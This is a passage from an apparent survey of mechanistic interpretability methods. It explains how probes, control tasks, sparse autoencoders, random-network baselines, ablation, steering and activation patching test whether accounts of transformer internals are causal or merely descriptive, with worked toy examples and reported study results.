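# Empirical tests for distinguishing causal accounts of neural network internals from redescriptions

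## What makes an account of a network causal

Interpretability research studies what happens inside artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and most other current AI. Developers choose a network's architecture, and training then automatically adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs score well, so nobody writes out the rules the network follows. Anyone who has the weights can record every number the network computes on an input, but the numbers have no labels. Researchers therefore propose descriptions of what parts of the network do, such as tracking whether a sentence is a question or copying a name.

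A *mechanistic account* is a claim about which internal parts produce a behaviour, what each does and how they depend on one another. A *redescription* fits the observed activity or behaviour but does not correctly predict what happens when someone changes the internals. Philosophers of science draw a similar distinction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon, and contrasts mechanistic models with merely descriptive ones, which do not try to capture causal structure.

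### The parts of a transformer

Most experiments on this question use transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a vector at each position that every later component reads from and adds to.

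The network then applies a stack of *layers*, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). *Attention heads* move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream. The MLP works on one position at a time, passing the vector through simple units called *neurons*, each of which holds a single number. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into *logits*, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

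Because each component only adds to the residual stream, the final vector at a position is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of every head and MLP at that position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this additive view as central because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from single components. The split is approximate because normalisation steps rescale the vector along the way.

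The numbers a network computes internally while processing an input are its *activations*. A property of the input may correspond to a single neuron or to a *direction*, a weighted combination of neurons. The value along a direction is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by its weight. Several directions together make a *subspace*. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that researchers can list and test single neurons directly, whereas finding a direction usually requires fitting an extra model on top of the network.

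### Interventions and causes

Most of this work relies on the interventionist account of causation, which comes from philosophy and statistics. The philosopher James Woodward sets it out in *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this account, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The way X is changed matters because X and Y can share a cause. Low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms, so the reading predicts a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm), where "do" marks a value that someone set rather than observed. A proper intervention cuts X off from its usual causes and affects Y only through X. Giving patients a pill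 to test a drug fails the second condition if they improve because of the act of being treated rather than the drug.

In a network, an *intervention* sets an internal state to a chosen value and lets the rest of the network run on from it. Mueller and colleagues express the result as an indirect effect. Let m be some measure of the output, x the input, and V an internal state whose natural value on x is v. The effect of setting V to v′ is

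IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x).

Experimenters on neural networks have an advantage over doctors and economists because they can set a variable V exactly and run the same input twice. But they cannot assume that they have changed only V. Replacing a vector of activations changes everything the vector encodes, including variables the experimenters have not thought of. The experiment measures the effect of replacing the whole vector, so attributing that effect to V remains a hypothesis.

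### A network that carries what it does not use

Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, and outputs a. Its hidden layer has two neurons, h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and its output is y = 1·h₁ + 0·h₂. A *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property of the input from the activations, can predict b from this layer with perfect accuracy. However, intervening on the neurons shows that the output does not depend on this encoding of b. Setting h₂ to 1 − b leaves y unchanged on every input, while setting h₁ to 1 − a always flips it.

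Suppose next that a and b are always equal in a researcher's data. Then h₂ predicts the output as well as h₁ does, and the statement "the network outputs whatever h₂ holds" fits every observation. More data of the same kind could never refute this statement, but a single intervention on h₂ does.

Real networks seldom keep variables in separate neurons. If the hidden layer instead computes h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, and the output is y = (h₁ + h₂)/2, then y is again a. Both neurons now vary with b, but an intervention that changes b alone moves them by equal and opposite amounts, along the direction (1, −1), and leaves the output unchanged. Zeroing h₁, however, gives y = (a − b)/2, which depends on b. A researcher who intervened on one neuron at a time might wrongly conclude that the original network used b, so a badly chosen intervention can mislead as much as a probe.

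Trained networks also show a gap between the information they carry and the information they use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where closing a bracket correctly requires finding the most recent one still open. Probes could recover how deeply a position was nested and how far apart brackets were in the nesting structure. Removing the nesting-depth directions, or a few of the distance directions, barely reduced accuracy. On the harder versions of the task, blocking only the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a randomly chosen link cut it by 0.014. This case is less clear-cut than the toy example, because further interventions showed that the depth and distance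 directions help compute where the attention goes. Accuracy can therefore survive the removal of a direction that the network uses.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, swapping in different activations at the tokens covering the objects flips the answer, although probes find little trace of the count there. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a component has no effect on the answer. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from the same tokens, but swapping their activations no longer affects the answer.

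### Four claims of increasing strength

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare interpretability with neuroscience, where researchers met the same difficulties decades earlier. They separate several inferences that are easy to run together, and four claims about a component follow from their scheme:

- the information is present in it;
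- the network uses that information;
- the component has a specific role;
- the roles are organised in a specific way.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Pearl's ladder of causal questions in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Its rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and the counterfactual (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

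Showing that information is present in a layer requires only an association between that information and the layer's activations. In Joshi and colleagues' running example, a chat model refuses some requests and complies with others. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there. But the layer may have no part in producing the refusal, because something else encoded in an earlier layer could cause both the refusal and the activations the probe reads.

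To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to intervene on that information and see the behaviour change. If setting a layer's activations makes the model refuse more often, those activations affect refusal under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues warn against calling this *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways might have the same effect and this one might fail on new kinds of prompt. They also hold that necessity, the claim that the output would have been different without the component, is a counterfactual and needs a model of what stays fixed. This requirement is easier to meet for a network than for a patient, since a researcher can rerun the identical input with one state altered. It is still hard to say what counts as the component's absence when everything downstream reacts to the change.

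We can know that a component matters without knowing what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) notes that a randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. Hu and colleagues give an example from songbirds. In zebra finches, the brain region Nif sends excitatory signals to another region, HVC, which neuroscientists believe generates the timing of the song. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues silenced Nif with a drug in five adult birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into something like the babble of juveniles. The same dose injected just above Nif did not affect the song. The team also destroyed Nif in five birds. When these birds resumed singing two days later, their songs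 were close to their original ones.

Silencing Nif would ruin the song if Nif stored or produced part of it, but also if HVC needed time to adjust to the sudden loss of an input it normally receives. The silencing experiment therefore could not distinguish between these accounts. The lesion results count heavily against the first, because the birds recovered their own particular songs without Nif or any practice from which to relearn them. Recordings from HVC supported the second. Activity there dropped immediately after a Nif lesion and recovered over the following hours and days, and the song recovered with it.

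Hu and colleagues cite work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, who found that when an attention head is removed, later components partly compensate within the same run, even though the network's weights are fixed. The amount of compensation varies with the input. The size of an effect therefore reflects the rest of the network as well as the component. To support a claim about a component's role, Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation it supposedly performs and to derive predictions about where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay the same.

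Organisation concerns how the roles depend on one another, and testing it requires comparing the results of several perturbations. Hu and colleagues give the example of a 2016 mouse study by Nuo Li and colleagues. While a mouse waits to make a trained movement, neurons in both halves of a motor-planning area show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might sustain this activity by itself, the halves might hold duplicate copies, or each might depend on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, the activity went off course and then quickly recovered. When they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The results suggest that the halves are partly redundant, and that either can keep the plan going and restore the other.

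The toy network has the same arrangement if we add a third neuron, h₃ = a, to the first version and let the output be the larger of h₁ and h₃. Zeroing either h₁ or h₃ alone leaves the output unchanged, but zeroing both fixes it at 0. Someone who tested the neurons only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the output.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly on this scale than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues compared wording with method for 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and 53.5 per cent of the claims they could score could be read as stronger than the method supports. In 12.4 per cent the gap was two rungs, typically because a paper reported a probe result as something the model "encodes". Language models did the scoring and agreed with one another only moderately, and humans checked part of it. The scheme also counts "encodes" as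 a strong causal claim, although many researchers use the word to mean "decodable". When Joshi and colleagues discounted such conventional phrases, the 53.5 per cent figure fell to 47. The study measures how readers could interpret the claims, and a result can be correct even if its wording is too strong.

### The indirect object identification task

Many of the best-known experiments use the same test case, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to study GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model receives an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to", and the correct next token is "Mary". GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but the task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses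 it because success is easy to score and earlier work on the same model provides findings for comparison.

Wang and colleagues mainly measured performance by the *logit difference*, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, it averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. A difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

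More than one rule produces the right answers. Wang and colleagues describe the task as predicting the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They also give a step-by-step procedure: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. The two rules always agree on sentences of this form, so correct answers alone cannot show which one GPT-2 small follows, if either.

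Wang and colleagues paired each sentence with a variant containing three unrelated names, such as "When Ruth and Peter went to the office, Alan gave a book to". The variant has the same grammar, but no name repeats and no single answer is correct. An experimenter can run the model on both sentences, copy one component's activation from the variant into the run on the original, and measure the logit difference again. If the difference falls sharply, the original activation was helping the model to favour "Mary" over "John".

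## Reading information out of activations

Many studies start by measuring what information a network's activations hold, which is easier than copying activations from one run to another and doesn't change what the network does. In the indirect object identification task, for example, a researcher might want to know whether GPT-2 small's activations encode which name occurs twice by the time the model reaches the last word.

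To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand sentences and saves the activation vector h at the last word of each, in some layer. Each vector gets a label, say 1 if the first name in the sentence is the repeated one and 0 if the second is. The probe estimates the probability of label 1 as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives the correct labels high probability, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score is the probe's accuracy on sentences it did not see in training. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small MLP, which can detect more complicated patterns.

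As the toy network showed, a probe can decode information that does not affect the output. A probe may also score highly because it learned the task from its labelled examples and used the activations only to identify which words are present.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on how much a probe learns by itself. Suppose the real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The control task gives every distinct word a random label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. No knowledge of grammar helps to predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang then define

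selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scored 97 per cent on the real task and 95 on the control would have a selectivity of only 2 points, and its high accuracy would be little evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that for labelling parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as MLP probes but more selective. MLP probes were more accurate on the harder task of predicting grammatical dependencies between words. Redesigning the MLP probes made them more selective with little loss of accuracy, though dropout, the most popular way of constraining such probes, often did not improve selectivity.

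*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model, and it scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The measure assumes that activations cannot contain the control task's random labels, but each label depends only on the word, so any activation that identifies the word also determines its label. A high control score may therefore come from activations that identify words clearly rather than from a probe that is good at memorising.

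*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy as the measure of a probe with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects how much effort it takes to extract a property as well as how successfully the probe extracts it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) showed that researchers can game accuracy or simplicity if they report only one of them, and recommended reporting the trade-off between the two.

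Control tasks remain in use, often adapted to rule out a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, so position alone cannot explain their success. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

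### Erasing a property

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence models on data where the task either did or did not require a grammatical property (verb tense, or whether the subject or object was singular or plural). Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. This held even when the models learned their word vectors from scratch, which rules out earlier training as the source of the information.

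Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore added an intervention. They studied BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words. To erase a property, they trained a linear probe for it and removed the direction the probe relied on. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

A new probe trained on h′ may still find the property along another direction, so the procedure repeats until linear probes fail. The edited activations then go into the layer that predicts the missing word, and any change in the predictions measures how much the model relied on the property. Elazar and colleagues found that a property could be easy to probe but matter little for these predictions.

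Erasure can also mislead. Removing many directions damages other information, so the effect should be compared with that of removing the same number of random directions. Removing too few leaves copies of the property behind. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that, for this reason, ablating a single direction does not test whether a network depends on the information. The paper's probes passed the usual controls. Probes for the parity of a sequence scored between 0.9997 and 1, while control probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 0.498 and 0.502. These scores don't show how many directions carry the property. If removing one direction leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, a researcher has to train a new probe on the remaining activations before drawing any conclusion.

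### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher has to name the property in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. Its starting point is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. From an activation vector x, the SAE computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

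The vector z is usually many times longer than x, and its entries are called *latents*. Each column of W_dec is one direction in a learned dictionary, and the matching latent sets how much of that direction goes into x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of x. The function f sets many latents to zero. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them towards zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some designs drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents. Researchers then collect the texts on which a latent is most active and describe what they have in common, usually with a language model.

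This objective does not depend on what the network does with x afterwards. An SAE might score well by capturing regularities in the text itself, or because some of its tens of thousands of dictionary directions will always correlate with a given concept. A *null baseline* helps rule out these explanations. The researcher applies the same method where the thing it supposedly detects is missing, and compares the scores.

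Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They also trained SAEs on the same models as they were before training, and on copies with random numbers in place of the weights. As a further control, they gave each token in a trained model a new random vector every time it occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used each description to judge which tokens would activate the latent.

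In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with inconsistent words stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. A random network can score well because it still turns the same word into the same vector. If the input is a sparse mixture of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is the same mixture along new directions. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent in layer 12 responded to the word "trainers", and one in layer 4 to "papers". A description of such a latent can be accurate without describing anything the network has learned.

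The latents did differ in a way that the average scores did not show. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad latents still had accurate descriptions. In random networks, the latents continued to respond to only one or a few tokens, and the broader ones were harder to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks. They also cite work on chess-playing models, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

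### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They began with artificial data with known features. Each data point mixed about 20 of 3,200 features, some far more common than others, in a space of 100 dimensions. All four SAE designs they tested accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the best recovered 43 per cent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well without finding most of the true features.

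The tests on real networks, where nobody knows the true features, compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions keep their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learns. In the *frozen encoder*, the pattern that activates each latent stays random, though its threshold is learned. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each dictionary direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value, where 1 means the same direction.

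Automatic descriptions scored almost the same for the soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90). The table gives three other measures for one SAE design in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Sparse probing is the accuracy of a probe that uses only one latent, where chance is 0.5. In causal editing, experimenters replace some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to try to change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its answer for the language as French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

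| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues tested trained SAEs against five versions of the baselines, using two SAE designs and three layers, for a total of 30 comparisons per measure. Trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing.

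The sceptics' strongest evidence is that trained SAEs never significantly beat the soft-frozen decoder at causal editing in six comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the decoder's directions could reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A dictionary can therefore score well on editing even if its directions do not match the network's own features, although researchers who label and edit single latents usually assume that they do.

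Defenders of SAEs can point out that trained SAEs did significantly better than those with a fully frozen encoder or decoder in 19 of 24 comparisons for sparse probing and in 20 of 24 for causal editing. The four editing comparisons without a significant difference all came from one design in layer 19 of Gemma, where the trained SAE scored 0.51. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, since it would preserve every other fact, so there was almost no room for a difference in this setting. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because a direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a learned component of length 0.6, and the encoder is free to adapt to it. Each condition had only three training runs, too few for a non-significant difference to show that two methods are equally good.

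Training an SAE thus adds something these measures can detect, but a high score alone is poor evidence that a particular latent is a unit the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and suggest that anyone proposing a new design should report the three baselines alongside it.

### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the test by chance.

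Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Methods that rely on interventions are not exempt, since some can align an algorithm with a random network. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternative hypotheses about the computation. The experimenter applies the same method to B altered networks and computes

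p = (1 + number of altered networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 altered networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048). Which alteration to use depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters, while randomising only the layers above the word vectors tests whether those layers add anything. An experimenter can also shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the network.

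Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but in any given layer they were not significantly better than probes on randomised copies. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on randomised copies. Probes on a random network can do well on both tasks because its activations still reflect which words it received, and a word such as "terrible" is strong evidence about whether a review is positive. The film review result, which is based on 1,000 sentences, shows that this probing experiment cannot distinguish what BERT learned from what can be predicted from the words alone. It does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

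The third task reproduced a well-known experiment on whether language models have a map of the world. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m, and the null kept the trained word vectors but randomised the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the difference from the null was highly significant. The test supports the claim that much of the map is in the word vectors and that the later layers improve it, which is narrower than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

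Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the field's improvements so far, including amnesic probing and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is their answer to the objection that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. They also call their test a low bar, since several incompatible explanations of a network may all pass it. For probes, a significant result shows only that training made a property easier to read from the activations.

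### Latent reasoning models

Chatbots often reason by writing out intermediate steps. *Latent reasoning models* instead feed a hidden vector back in as the next input for a few steps before producing an answer. This leaves no text to inspect, so it is especially tempting to rely on readouts. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compares what readouts suggested about these hidden vectors with the results of interventions. It covers two such systems, Coconut and CODI, mainly in versions built on GPT-2 small with six hidden steps.

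On a task that requires following links through a graph, Coconut's creators made the model continue in text after each hidden step and measured the probability it gave to each possible next node. The probability first spread over several candidates and then concentrated on those leading to the target. They interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a graph one level at a time. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model, *pause-as-thought*, which went through the same training stages but received fixed learned tokens instead of its own hidden vectors. They also trained a version of Coconut that kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages, and the pattern reversed. The feedback of hidden vectors is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the pattern.

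The other task is school arithmetic. CODI's creators had passed its hidden vectors through the network's final matrix and found intermediate results among the tokens with the highest logits. This suggested that the model uses its hidden steps as a scratchpad. But intermediate results appeared among the top tokens more often in the pause-as-thought control than in CODI. In every model, the order of the hidden steps also matched the order of the written solution much less closely after the early steps.

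Aswal and colleagues then removed the hidden steps altogether when testing the models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without them.

| Model | Graph, with | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

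Coconut depends heavily on its hidden steps for arithmetic but hardly needs them on the graph task, where the readout had suggested an elaborate search. Aswal and colleagues used activation patching, running each model on one problem and inserting the hidden steps from another. On arithmetic, inserting all the hidden steps moved the output of both Coconut versions and CODI towards the answer to the problem the steps came from, and did so more than patching the prompt. The hidden steps therefore have a large effect on the answers of the mixed-stage Coconut, even though it did better at arithmetic without them. On the graph task, inserting the hidden steps had almost no effect in any model, whereas patching the prompt had a strong one.

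To test whether the hidden steps on the graph task could affect the answer, Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in each hidden vector to which the model's error was most sensitive. Removing these directions reduced accuracy on arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. On the graph task, removing the sensitive directions did not reduce accuracy, but strongly amplifying them changed the answers of Coconut and the pause-as-thought model more often than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that the categories "used" and "bypassed" are too crude. The graph result supports this less strongly than the arithmetic result does, because the directions were amplified up to a hundredfold, which may have pushed activations far outside the model's normal range. The experiment therefore shows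 that these directions can affect an answer, but not whether they ordinarily do.

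## Removing, adding and swapping internal states

Researchers can remove, amplify or swap the states of attention heads, MLPs and directions in ordinary transformers, much as Aswal and colleagues did with hidden steps. They compare the network's normal output with its output after the change, so what the result means depends on what replaced the original state.

### Ablation

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, with its average over many inputs (*mean ablation*) or with its value on an unrelated input (*resample ablation*). Suppose a neuron outputs 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular, and later layers work properly only if the value is near 10. Setting the neuron to 0 removes the information about whether the subject is plural, but it also removes the constant 10, so the model may fail even on tasks unrelated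 to grammatical number. Setting it to the mean, 10, removes only the information. Resampling sets it to 9 or 11, which keeps the value realistic but leaves it correct about half the time.

Zero ablation therefore shows what happens when a component contributes nothing. Mean ablation shows what happens when its contribution stops varying with the input, and resample ablation shows what happens when its contribution reflects a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) considers mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. But the mean can also be a value that never occurs, like the 10 in this example. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument for resampling because zeros and means may both take the network too far from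 any state it could actually reach.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured one side effect of ablation. Before applying the final matrix, a transformer divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves every other contribution larger. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens that head normally did most to predict. The other contributions grew on 100 per cent of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75 per cent under mean ablation and 90.66 per cent under resampling. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head's own contribution had increased that logit.

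Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They pair a true statement with a matching false one and look at a neuron that responds differently to the two. Let m be the midpoint between its two activations, and let Δ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

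A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the activation from the other statement. If the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which is a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of 2, which doubles the signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be large for pairs where Δ is small.

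### Steering

*Steering* adds a direction v to an activation vector h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. To find a direction for refusal, a researcher might average the activations on requests the model refuses and subtract the average on requests it answers. If adding this direction makes the model refuse more often, the direction may represent refusal. But adding any direction with a large enough α can disrupt the model, and a disrupted model may also fail to answer.

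Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of random vectors of the same length, because longer vectors tend to have larger effects. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared steering vectors built from different sets of questions and found that giving them equal length removed much of the difference in how strongly they steered the model.

A second safeguard is to measure side effects. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT towards explaining things by analogy, using a vector that raised the analogy score from 2.74 to 3.53. The vector also raised another of the paper's scores to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left that score at about 3.22. Because the vector might have worked by making the text simpler, the experimenters also tried it on creative writing prompts that did not invite analogies. The outputs contained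 more analogies, grew from 49 to 57 tokens and remained fluent. Subtracting the vector on prompts that normally draw out analogies lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41, which suggests that the model already used something along this direction.

Random directions are a weak comparison, though, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, most of them barely overlap with anything the network uses. If a vector has a larger effect on the behaviour than random directions do, its effect is specific, but it may come from a property other than the one in the vector's label.

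### Activation patching

*Activation patching*, the copying of activations between runs, needs a pair of inputs. In the indirect object task, the clean sentence might end "John gave a book to" and the corrupted one "Mary gave a book to", so that the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". The experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean sentence, save its activations and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
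2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and record the same difference.
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but replace one component's activation with its saved clean value and let the rest of the network run on from there.
4. Calculate how far the difference has moved back towards its clean value.

The usual measure is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean sentence, −1 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, the recovery is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent. In this setting, that component's clean activation is enough to restore three quarters of the lost logit difference in favour of "Mary".

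A patch can score as partial recovery when it has only damaged the model. If it disrupts the model so badly that both names get the same logit, the logit difference rises from −1 to 0, and the formula gives 25 per cent recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately. They generally prefer logit differences to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

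The pair of inputs determines what patching can detect. Both sentences above require a name next, so a component that detects only that a name is needed has almost the same activation in both, and patching it has little effect. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can take activations from "The Louvre is in" to find components that handle the landmark, or from an Italian translation to find those that handle the language. Ablation separates these two functions less easily because it removes everything a component carries. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, recommends zero ablation when no contrasting pair is available.

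*Denoising* copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour. *Noising* copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean activations they replace are necessary for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues used noising in the experiment with three unrelated names that they designed for the indirect object task.

An activation can be sufficient to restore a prediction even if most of the computation happens elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean value alone restores the prediction, because that value already reflects the information the head copied.

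*Path patching* traces the connections between components. Ordinary patching lets a change to one component, A, reach everything after it, while path patching sends A's new value to only one chosen component. Each component's input is a sum of earlier contributions, so the experimenter can replace A's term in one input and leave it unchanged in the others. If patching A changes a later component, C, then A may act on C only through a third component, B, or it may act on C directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching just the direct path from A to C changes C in the second case but not in the first.

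### Redundant and dependent parts

Noising and denoising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Let A and B feed into C, with 1 for a clean value and 0 for a corrupted one. An AND gate sets C to 1 only if both inputs are 1, while an OR gate does so if either input is 1. The table shows the value of C after each patch.

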